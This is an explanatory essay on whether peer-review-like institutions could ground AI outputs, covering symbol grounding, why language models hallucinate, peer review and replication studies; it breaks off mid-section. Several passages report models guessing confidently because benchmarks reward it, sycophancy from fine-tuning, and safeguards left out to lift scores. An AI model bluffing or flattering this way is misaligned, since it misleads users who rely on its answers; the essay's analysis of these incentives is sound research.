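# Can institutional checks like scientific peer review ground the outputs of AI systems?

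## What language models lack, and why they err with confidence

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to answer medical questions, summarise research and draft legal documents. The answers read well and many are right, but the false ones tend to sound as assured as the true ones. Researchers usually call such an error a hallucination. A plainer name is "confident error", meaning a false or unsupported claim stated without any sign of doubt.

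Scientists have long faced a version of this problem, since none of them can personally repeat everything that others report. They rely on institutional checks instead. Specialists assess a paper before a journal publishes it, other laboratories repeat the experiment, and researchers whose results keep failing these checks lose standing. There are now proposals to check the outputs of AI systems in a comparable way, using documents, programs, other models, human reviewers or some organised combination of them. How much such checks can achieve depends on what the models lack.

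### Learning from text

*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes two stages in building a model. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict that text better. It picks up broad knowledge, along with the text's errors, biases and outdated information, but nothing from after a cutoff date. In fine-tuning, people typically rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly. This makes the model useful and responsive to instructions, but it also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which is a problem when a researcher asks for criticism.

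Pre-training does not reward truth as such. If the training text contains the sentence "the trial enrolled 412 patients", the model does better by giving that sentence a high probability, whether or not 412 patients enrolled. A falsehood that many people have repeated therefore influences the model more than a truth that nobody wrote down. A person who doubts the figure can call the hospital, but a model without tools can check it only against what it learned from other people's writing.

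### Two senses of grounding

People often describe this lack by calling language models "ungrounded", and the word covers two different complaints.

The older complaint is about meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, rather than only to the people who read them. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to other entries and never to an actual horse. Harnad thought that at least some symbols must connect to the world through the senses. Grounding in meaning is the link between a word and the thing it refers to.

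Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the same worry to language models with a thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never been on land, taps the cable and learns which patterns of signal tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. A present-day model would be able to answer this question, since its training text contains far more advice about bears than two islanders would ever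 exchange. Whether that shows a grasp of meaning or an excellent imitation of it is still disputed.

Some of the best evidence against a strict reading of the argument comes from studies of people blind from birth, which Trott reviews in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. Blind people's judgements of which colours resemble each other are often quite close to those of sighted people. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim and others, blind and sighted participants did equally well at predicting whether two objects of the same kind (two bananas, two pairs of trousers) would share a colour. Language can evidently convey a good deal of knowledge about things the learner has never perceived. Kim and her co-authors add that people use what they hear to build causal theories of how things come to have their colours, and doubt that text-analysis programs do the same. Trott concludes that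 grounding comes in degrees, and that concrete words probably depend on it more than abstract ones.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured those degrees in models. They took about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales and had four models rate the same words under the same instructions. Seven of the scales cover qualities not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measure how much one experiences it through a given sense, and five how much one experiences it by moving a given part of the body. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people at least as closely as people agreed with each other. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, but in only 4 of 24 on the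 sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales, and all six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images came closer to human ratings, and that the gain was largest on the scales most closely related to sight. The strength of a scale's relation to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, but only about 26% in Gemini's gain over PaLM. The newer models surely differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies do not publish enough about training to isolate the effect of the images. Still, a general improvement would not obviously favour the visual scales.

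All four of those models are now old, and "trained on text" describes their successors less and less well. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, accepts images as well as text, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports results for its successor on tests in which the model does scientific work through a computer's command line and runs experiments on simulated systems. Current models therefore have some of the contact with things other than words that grounding in meaning may require.

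That would not settle the other complaint, which concerns grounding in evidence, meaning the support a claim has from a source, a calculation or an observation. The study of blind participants shows that people can understand a question and still lack the evidence to answer it correctly. When asked why polar bears are the colour they are, nearly all the sighted participants talked about white fur and camouflage, while some of the blind participants explained that the bears are black so as to absorb heat. (Their skin is black, under the fur.) This explanation is coherent but wrong about the fur, and correcting it takes a look at a bear or a report from someone who has looked. It is just as common for answers to be dependable without any understanding, as with a pocket calculator, which adds sums in euros correctly although "17 euros" means nothing to it.

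A checking institution might help ground a model's outputs in evidence even if it did nothing to ground their meaning, though it could arguably also substitute for direct experience. From here on, "grounding" by itself means grounding in evidence.

### Why models guess

Lack of evidence explains why a model is sometimes wrong, but not why it is confident, since a model without evidence could just as well output "I don't know". The best-known account of why models so often fail to do this is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of its four authors were at OpenAI. *Nature* published it in April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its argument has two parts, one for each stage of a model's development.

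The first half concerns pre-training, and it shows that errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and the task of sorting one kind from the other. Any language model can serve as a sorter: accept the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold and reject the rest. A model that generated only valid statements would have to be good at this sorting. Where the sorting is hard, generation must therefore go wrong too, and Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound:

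error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of erroneous ones, so V/E is tiny for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. δ comes from a weaker version of this test, which checks the model's probabilities at a single threshold. Pre-training tends to push δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

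Sorting valid statements from errors is easy when the statements follow a pattern, which is why models rarely misspell words. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not apply to national capitals, which appear many times in the data, and models seldom get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the proportion of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but in a simpler setting where the model was not asked questions and could not decline to answer.

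The theory explains invented references less well. Authors, journals and libraries all repeat the titles of papers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet fabricated citations have been among the most notorious confident errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than an ordinary database does.

The bound applies to models fresh from pre-training. Later training can escape it by giving up calibration, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. The second half of the argument is therefore about scoring. Most benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so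 guessing raises the average score however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses L points and declining still scores zero, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on how errors are scored. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined almost none. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead. If each error instead loses a point, o4-mini scores about −56 and GPT-5-mini about −5 out of 100, both below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues examined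 ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under that benchmark's instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose stating the marking scheme in the question so that the model can adjust, as a student does on learning that wrong answers lose marks. They tested this with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard cut GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who wants a high leaderboard score would leave it out. When the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

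The arithmetic is correct, but how much of real models' behaviour it explains is less certain, because nobody in this work trained a model under the new marking to see whether its errors fell. The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, and applying that result to real models requires the reasonable assumption that developers follow the scores. In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of three and nine points, because they answered questions they should have declined, even though each question stated the penalty. A 75% threshold helps only if a model's estimate of its chances is roughly right, and these models' estimates were much too high. Better marking would remove a reason to guess when unsure, but it cannot identify which of a model's beliefs are false. The safeguard cannot do so either when both answers repeat the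 same mistake. Finding those errors requires an outside check, which is a test that uses information the model did not generate.

### Two things called a hallucination rate

Published figures for confident error are easy to misread, because two quite different measurements go by the name "hallucination rate".

One of them concerns what a model does when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model did not get right and reports the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same month (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).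 Astra therefore gave a wrong answer to about three in five of the questions it did not get right, which does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false.

A model can know a great deal and still do badly by this measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, but a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of only 46, which implies that it answered wrongly on about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. That score and its 11% rate imply that it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as the table above suggests. The gap between 4% and 59% also shows that bluffing is not a fixed property of language models in 2026, since some developers have evidently trained most of it away, at least on questions of this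 kind.

The hallucination rate depends on the denominator. Kalai and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, which gives o4-mini a rate of 77% on SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis's formula would give 97% for the same results.

The other measurement, used for longer texts, is the share of claims that lack support. A reader or another model breaks a report into separate claims and compares each with the sources. If four out of forty claims are unsupported, the rate is 10%. The result depends on how finely the reader divides the text and what counts as support, and there is no standard for either. It also depends on what the model had to work from. A rate measured with retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use, is a poor guide to how the same model performs from memory. A low rate on one measure does not guarantee a low rate on the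 other. For example, a model might decline every trivia question it could not answer and still attribute the wrong conclusion to a paper it had been given.

### A memo with four faults

To compare the checks, suppose a hospital asks a model for a memo on a drug that may keep heart failure patients from returning to hospital after treatment, and on how to run a trial of it. The memo is fluent and mostly sound, but four of its claims are faulty.

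- It cites a paper that does not exist. This is a reference failure, and a search of a library catalogue would expose it in a minute.
- It cites a real paper as having found that the drug reduced readmissions, when the paper found no difference. This is a content failure. The catalogue search comes back clean, and somebody or something has to read the paper.
- It states that "150 patients per arm suffice" for a trial to detect a fall in readmissions from 30% to 20% with 80% power, that is, with an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.
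- It states that the drug works in patients over 80. Nobody has tested the drug in patients over 80.

The third claim needs no library, only a calculation. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the standard approximation for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)²

which comes to about 290. With 150 per arm, the trial would have only about a 52% chance of detecting the benefit, so the hospital could spend years and a good deal of money on what is nearly a coin toss.

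The fourth claim is harder to check because it has no citation to look up and no calculation to redo, and it may even be true. A reviewer who knows the field might notice that the trials enrolled younger patients, but only a study in older patients can supply the missing result. Until someone runs that study, the right entry in the memo is "unknown", an answer that earns no credit on most benchmarks.

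## What peer review does in science, and how many errors it catches

Peer review is the assessment of research by other people in the field, usually before publication. If the hospital's memo were a paper submitted to a medical journal, specialists who had no part in writing it would read it first.

### From submission to decision

At most journals, an editor first rejects manuscripts that are plainly unsuitable and sends the rest to a few specialists, often two or three. These reviewers write reports and recommend that the journal accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. The authors respond to the criticisms and revise, sometimes more than once, and the editor makes the decision. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) spent a little under two hours on a manuscript. But median times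 from submission to publication in biomedicine range from 70 to 558 days, according to Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*.

Computer scientists publish much of their work through conferences, and one of the largest, NeurIPS, has documented its review procedure in unusual detail. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the 2021 conference, which they chaired, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Authors submitted 9,122 anonymized papers by 28 May. About 700 "area chairs" helped find suitable reviewers from a pool of more than 8,000. By 3 August nearly every paper had at least three reviews, and authors had a week to reply. The reviewers then discussed each paper, and its area chair summarized the discussion and recommended a decision. More senior chairs compared standards across the conference and reviewed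 borderline cases. On 28 September authors learned that the conference had accepted 2,334 papers, about a quarter of submissions. Committee members were unpaid, and reviewers did not have to run the authors' code or repeat experiments at any stage.

### Reading a report and observing the world

Reviewers work mainly from the manuscript, which limits what they can find. They can notice that a paper contradicts itself, uses the wrong statistical test or draws a conclusion that its data do not support, but they usually cannot tell whether the data are genuine. Reviewers of the hospital's memo might well catch the undersized trial and the misreported paper, but the most they could do about the claim about patients over 80 is ask the authors to remove it.

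People often credit peer review with work that belongs to other checks.

| Activity | What the checker works on | New observations? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Wording, structure and presentation | No |
| Peer review | The manuscript, occasionally with its data and code | No |
| Auditing | The original data and code | No |
| Replication | The same question, in data the original study did not use | Yes |
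| Later correction | A published paper in which someone has reported a fault | Only if new data exposed the fault |

An audit is more thorough than a review because the auditor redoes the analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an audit in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Starting from the original authors' cleaned data, the teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles and could not reproduce 9% at all. Starting from the raw data, those figures were 28% and 37%. Much of the difficulty came from the steps between the raw and cleaned data, in which the original authors had excluded participants and constructed variables. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript is unlikely to spot a mistake in those steps.

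Even a perfect audit relies on observations that someone else made. If a faulty thermometer produced the data, the auditor will reproduce the wrong temperature. Only a replication or some other new study tests the claim itself again.

### What makes criticism work

Researchers check only some results by repeating them and take many others on trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) points out. In large physics experiments, participants cannot assess one another's contributions, because each has expertise that the others lack. Philosophers and sociologists have therefore asked how a community might deserve trust when no member can verify everything.

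In an influential 1942 account, the sociologist Robert Merton listed organised scepticism among the norms of science. This is the expectation that scientists suspend judgement and examine every claim by logical and empirical standards. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to the requirement that scientists submit their work to scrutiny by fellow experts. He did not think scientists were unusually doubtful or honest people, which is why the word "organised" is important.

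Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* sets out the philosopher Helen Longino's four conditions for this scrutiny. A community needs recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. It must change its views when criticism is good, which Longino calls uptake. Critics and authors need shared public standards, so that an objection can be more than an expression of taste. Qualified members must have equal intellectual authority, so that a famous professor's objection does not count for more than a good one from a newcomer.

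These conditions rest on Longino's view that data support a conclusion only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption rarely notice it. A panel of cardiologists might all assume that a drug tested in 60-year-olds works the same way in 85-year-olds. A geriatrician would be more likely to object. Longino therefore holds that a varied community is better at criticism than a uniform one, apart from any question of fairness.

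Real reviewing falls short of her conditions, most visibly on equality. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of a computer science conference where reviewers could see who wrote each paper. The odds of a favourable recommendation were about 1.6 times as high for papers by famous authors or from prestigious universities, and about twice as high for papers from prestigious companies.

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, looked at how a community should divide its efforts between rival approaches. Suppose ten laboratories are searching for a treatment, and approach A looks better than approach B. If all ten pursue A, they have a 70% chance of success. If only seven do so, the chance is still 65%, since each additional laboratory adds less than the one before, and the remaining three have a 30% chance with B. Provided that the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that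 at least one works is

1 − (0.35 × 0.70) = 75.5%

The community does better if the laboratories split up, even if every laboratory agrees that A is more promising. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can lead them to do so. With all ten laboratories on A, each has a 7% chance of making the discovery, so a laboratory gains by switching to B if it has more than a 7% chance of succeeding there alone. Ambition can therefore keep some researchers working on an approach that a group with no interest in credit might abandon.

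Credit can also reward cheating, because a scientist who wants recognition and is unlikely to be caught has as much reason to invent a result as to work for one. The philosopher David Hull thought scientists' fear for their reputations was enough to keep their reports honest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this holds only if cheats can expect to be caught reasonably soon.

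Criticism and competition both depend on researchers hearing about each other's work, but hearing more can also lead them to abandon the better option. Zollman showed how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it, with each result one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. When the four pool their results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again, and because work on the old one gives no information about the new, the mistake is permanent. If the most optimistic researcher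 had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and carried on testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which each member saw only two neighbours' results reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took longer. When members shared results with fewer others, a run of misleading results affected only part of the group, and the rest had time to correct it.

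It is doubtful how far this applies to real science. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* that the benefit disappears under many other settings of the model, and that cutting communication is poor general advice. Zollman (2025) has since concluded that there is no single answer even to whether more connections help or harm. The example of the four researchers still shows that agreement can come too early, and that people who agree after hearing the same misleading evidence provide less confirmation than their number suggests. This is a reason to ask reviewers to write their reports before they see anyone else's.

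### Errors planted on purpose

The simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to insert known errors into a paper. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 10% of these reviewers found four or more and 16% found none. The trial also tested two popular reforms, hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and each group averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 weaknesses.

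Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers, then sent the papers one after another to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. The reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so even on the third paper they missed two-thirds on average. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had little effect.

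These figures are for single reviewers, and journals normally use several. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 64% of them, or nearly six out of nine. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder for everyone to find, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones. In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. They were especially poor at noticing errors to do with the context of the study.

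The results may also understate how many errors reviewers can find, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has good reason to recommend rejection and stop looking. This does not explain the errors missed by reviewers who did not recommend rejection. They found fewer errors than the others, and under 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation in any of the papers.

Reviewers do no better at finding authors' own mistakes than at finding planted errors, which suggests that planted errors are not unusually well hidden. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in the reporting of a set of randomised trials.

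Another way to judge peer review is by how much it changes papers. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before review, with their later journal versions. The main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10% of cases, and in half the changes were minor, according to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), which summarises an article in *Nature*. When conclusions did change, they more often became cautious than bold. The comparison covered only the abstracts of papers that journals eventually accepted, so it leaves out manuscripts that reviewers stopped. It also can't show whether the other conclusions survived because they were sound or because reviewers missed their flaws.

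### Two committees, the same papers

Most papers contain no planted errors, and nobody has an answer key for their quality, but a conference can test whether a second set of reviewers would reach the same decision. NeurIPS has done this twice, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and look back on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues report the 2021 experiment.

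| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The lottery figure is the share of papers the committees would have disagreed on if each had accepted the same share of papers but chosen them at random. In 2021 each committee's acceptance rate was 22.7%, so they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. Their actual decisions were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement seems to be lower at journals. Porsdam Mann and colleagues give an average agreement between journal reviewers of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

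Another committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Part of this inconsistency came from papers that were close to the line. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements over papers that an area chair had marked as borderline, the rate of split decisions fell from 23% to 16%. Rejections were also much more consistent than acceptances. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

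A few of the disagreements concerned outright errors. In 2021 one committee accepted four papers that the conference ultimately rejected for what it judged to be a fatal flaw. One of the four had been chosen for special prominence. All four would have appeared if the more lenient committee had been the only one to review them. In two more cases the committees saw a flaw but could not agree whether it was fatal.

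Cortes and Lawrence traced most of the inconsistency to the reviewers' individual opinions. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

After they removed the effect of leniency, reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality and their individual opinions each accounted for about half of the remaining variation in scores. Discussion had little effect on agreement between the committees. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when the initial reviews came out and 0.586 at the end of the process.

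Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees that both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly. For a better measure of success, they compared each paper's review score with the number of citations it had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores and citations were unrelated. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to another outlet, those with higher scores received more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence more than truth, and accepted papers all score fairly well, which makes any relationship between their scores and citations harder to detect.

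### Repeating the studies

Replication tests published claims more directly. The Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the replication effects were on average half as large.

The largest recent successor is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size, and other researchers reviewed the plans in advance. The usual standard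 for a successful replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and 49% of the papers met it. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

The half that failed to replicate were not necessarily false. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success, and the proportion of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. A replication also never matches the original exactly. If a 2009 study of American voters used Barack Obama as its example of a president, the replicators must decide whether to use him again or the current president, and the wrong choice could make a sound finding appear to fail. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, adds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle the matter. When he combined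 each pair and corrected for likely bias in the original, between 59% and 81% of the pairs still showed evidence of an effect, but the combined estimates of its size were much closer to the replication's than to the original's. Many published effects seem to be real but much weaker than reported.

All of these papers had passed peer review, and more careful reading might not have stopped them. Suppose twenty laboratories each test a treatment that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold, one of them will on average get a significant result by chance. If only that laboratory writes up its result, the reviewers receive a manuscript with nothing wrong in it and never see the other laboratories' evidence against the claim.

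Experts can evidently still recognise many weak findings by reading, when asked to. In two other parts of SCORE, people judged from the published claims which ones would replicate, and they were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). That leaves about one in every four or five forecasts wrong, and only new data can show which ones. Collecting such data takes a lot of work. SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 papers and involved 865 researchers, but completed replications for only 164 of the papers.

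### What an imitation would need

A system for checking AI outputs the way scientists check claims would need at least five properties, some of which science itself has only in part.

- Independent judges. Reviewers usually form their opinions separately, and the NeurIPS results suggest that they do not simply echo one another. Their independence is incomplete, because editors tend to choose reviewers from networks they already know, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues note. Copies of a single AI model would be less independent still.
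- Access to evidence. This is one of the weakest points. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers that SCORE assessed. Access makes a large difference: where authors had shared both data and code, 91% of the papers tested were at least approximately reproducible, compared with 38% where the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.
- Relevant skill. Reviewers know their fields, but the planted errors show that this does not make them good at finding faults, and nobody has found a reliable way to improve them. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. Willing reviewers are also becoming scarcer. At five journals owned by the publisher Elsevier, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 44% in 2010 to 31% in 2017.
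- Consequences for error. Authors can lose their reputations if someone exposes a serious error, but reviewers who miss one risk almost nothing. Most are unpaid and anonymous, and at one ecology journal that lets them sign their reports, fewer than 6% do. Signatures alone would not solve the problem, since the reviewers whom Godlee and colleagues asked to sign found no more errors than the rest.
- A route to correction. Journals can correct or retract a paper, but they may take a long time to do it. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. It did not retract the paper until 2010.

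## The argument that a checking institution can stand in for direct experience

No one has personally observed more than a small part of what science has discovered, yet many of the claims scientists make are well supported. Perhaps a language model, which has observed nothing itself, could gain support for its claims in the same way, by belonging to a community whose rules catch mistakes. The argument has the following steps.

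1. Scientists know most of what they know from other people's reports.
2. Science is reliable because scientists criticise, test and correct one another's claims.
3. That reliability comes from the arrangement, which does not need every member to observe the world.
4. People can build such an arrangement around language models.

If all four are true, a language model inside the right institution could produce claims as well supported as those of scientists, despite having no direct experience. The argument is only about evidence, so the model's words might still mean nothing to it.

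### Relying on other people's reports

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a well-known defence of the idea that most knowledge is second-hand. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, but he had never gathered the evidence, and life is too short to do so for every such belief. He argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, or even being able to understand that evidence, so long as she has good reasons to think that someone else has it. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted he could ever follow the case for relativity, but he thought it rational to believe the physicists. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

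Hardwig also identified a limit, which is that a person's reasons for believing an expert is competent add nothing to the case for the expert's claim. Suppose a nurse believes that a drug works because a cardiologist told her so, the cardiologist relies on a guideline, and the guideline is based on a trial. Everyone in this chain is behaving sensibly, but if nobody ran the trial, the chain gives no evidence that the drug works. Hardwig concluded that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

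Listeners can often check an informant's track record or look for a second witness, so some philosophers think he exaggerated this dependence. But those checks usually consist of more reports. A patient who asks several doctors about a cardiologist's reputation still depends on doctors, but chooses more carefully which ones to depend on.

A language model is in a weaker position than Hardwig's layperson. The layperson has some reason to think that the expert has looked into the matter, but pre-training takes no account of whether a writer has done so. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but cannot themselves reflect on why it is true. Many would dispute the second claim now that models can give reasons and find faults in them. But the reasons need not be inside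 the model for its outputs to be grounded in evidence. An institution could supply them by recording each claim's source and how the source's author found out.

Hila's greater worry is that if people get used to accepting answers that are usually right, fewer of them will learn to judge the reasons, and a checking institution would eventually run short of checkers. Hila offers no measurements to support this prediction.

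### Whether experiment does the work

Experiments, rather than criticism, may be what makes science reliable, with reviewers adding little. The many planted errors that reviewers missed give this view some support, as do the published findings that later failed to replicate. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, also have a low opinion of most published papers. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), they point out that other researchers rarely or never cite most of them. They think peer-reviewed publication is useful mainly because it shows who belongs to the body of experts.

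They also describe a small group of physicists who have rejected relativity for decades. The group has its own manuscript server and its own journals, which a non-scientist could not tell from ordinary ones, but it lacks the reliability of ordinary science. Journals and citations evidently do not guarantee good criticism, so copying them for AI systems would not guarantee it either.

But experiments alone are not enough, as another of Collins and Thorne's examples shows. In the early days of a powerful gas laser called the TEA laser, many scientists tried to build one from circuit diagrams. One component, a capacitor about the size of a car battery, was heavy, so they stood it on the bench, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the upper electrode.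 This kept the connecting lead short, which was essential because the laser used very rapid pulses of current. Scientists who copied the habit could succeed without knowing the reason for it.

A scientist whose laser failed had made a real observation, but would have been wrong to conclude that the design was faulty. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch making a similar point, that a layperson who got into a laboratory and obtained a result that contradicted chemistry could rightly assume he had made a mistake. An observation becomes good evidence only when competent people have asked how someone made it and what else could explain it. Science is therefore reliable because of criticism and experiment together, and an institution that copies only the criticism leaves out experiment, which is the source of new information.

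### A paper that physicists ignored

The way experts decide what to take seriously challenges the third step, that not every member of the arrangement needs to observe the world. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a paper by a university physics professor to a small group of physicists who worked on detecting gravitational waves. The paper argued that the standard detector design, which sends laser light along airless tubes, could not detect the waves. One of the physicists said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but the group chose not to pursue it.

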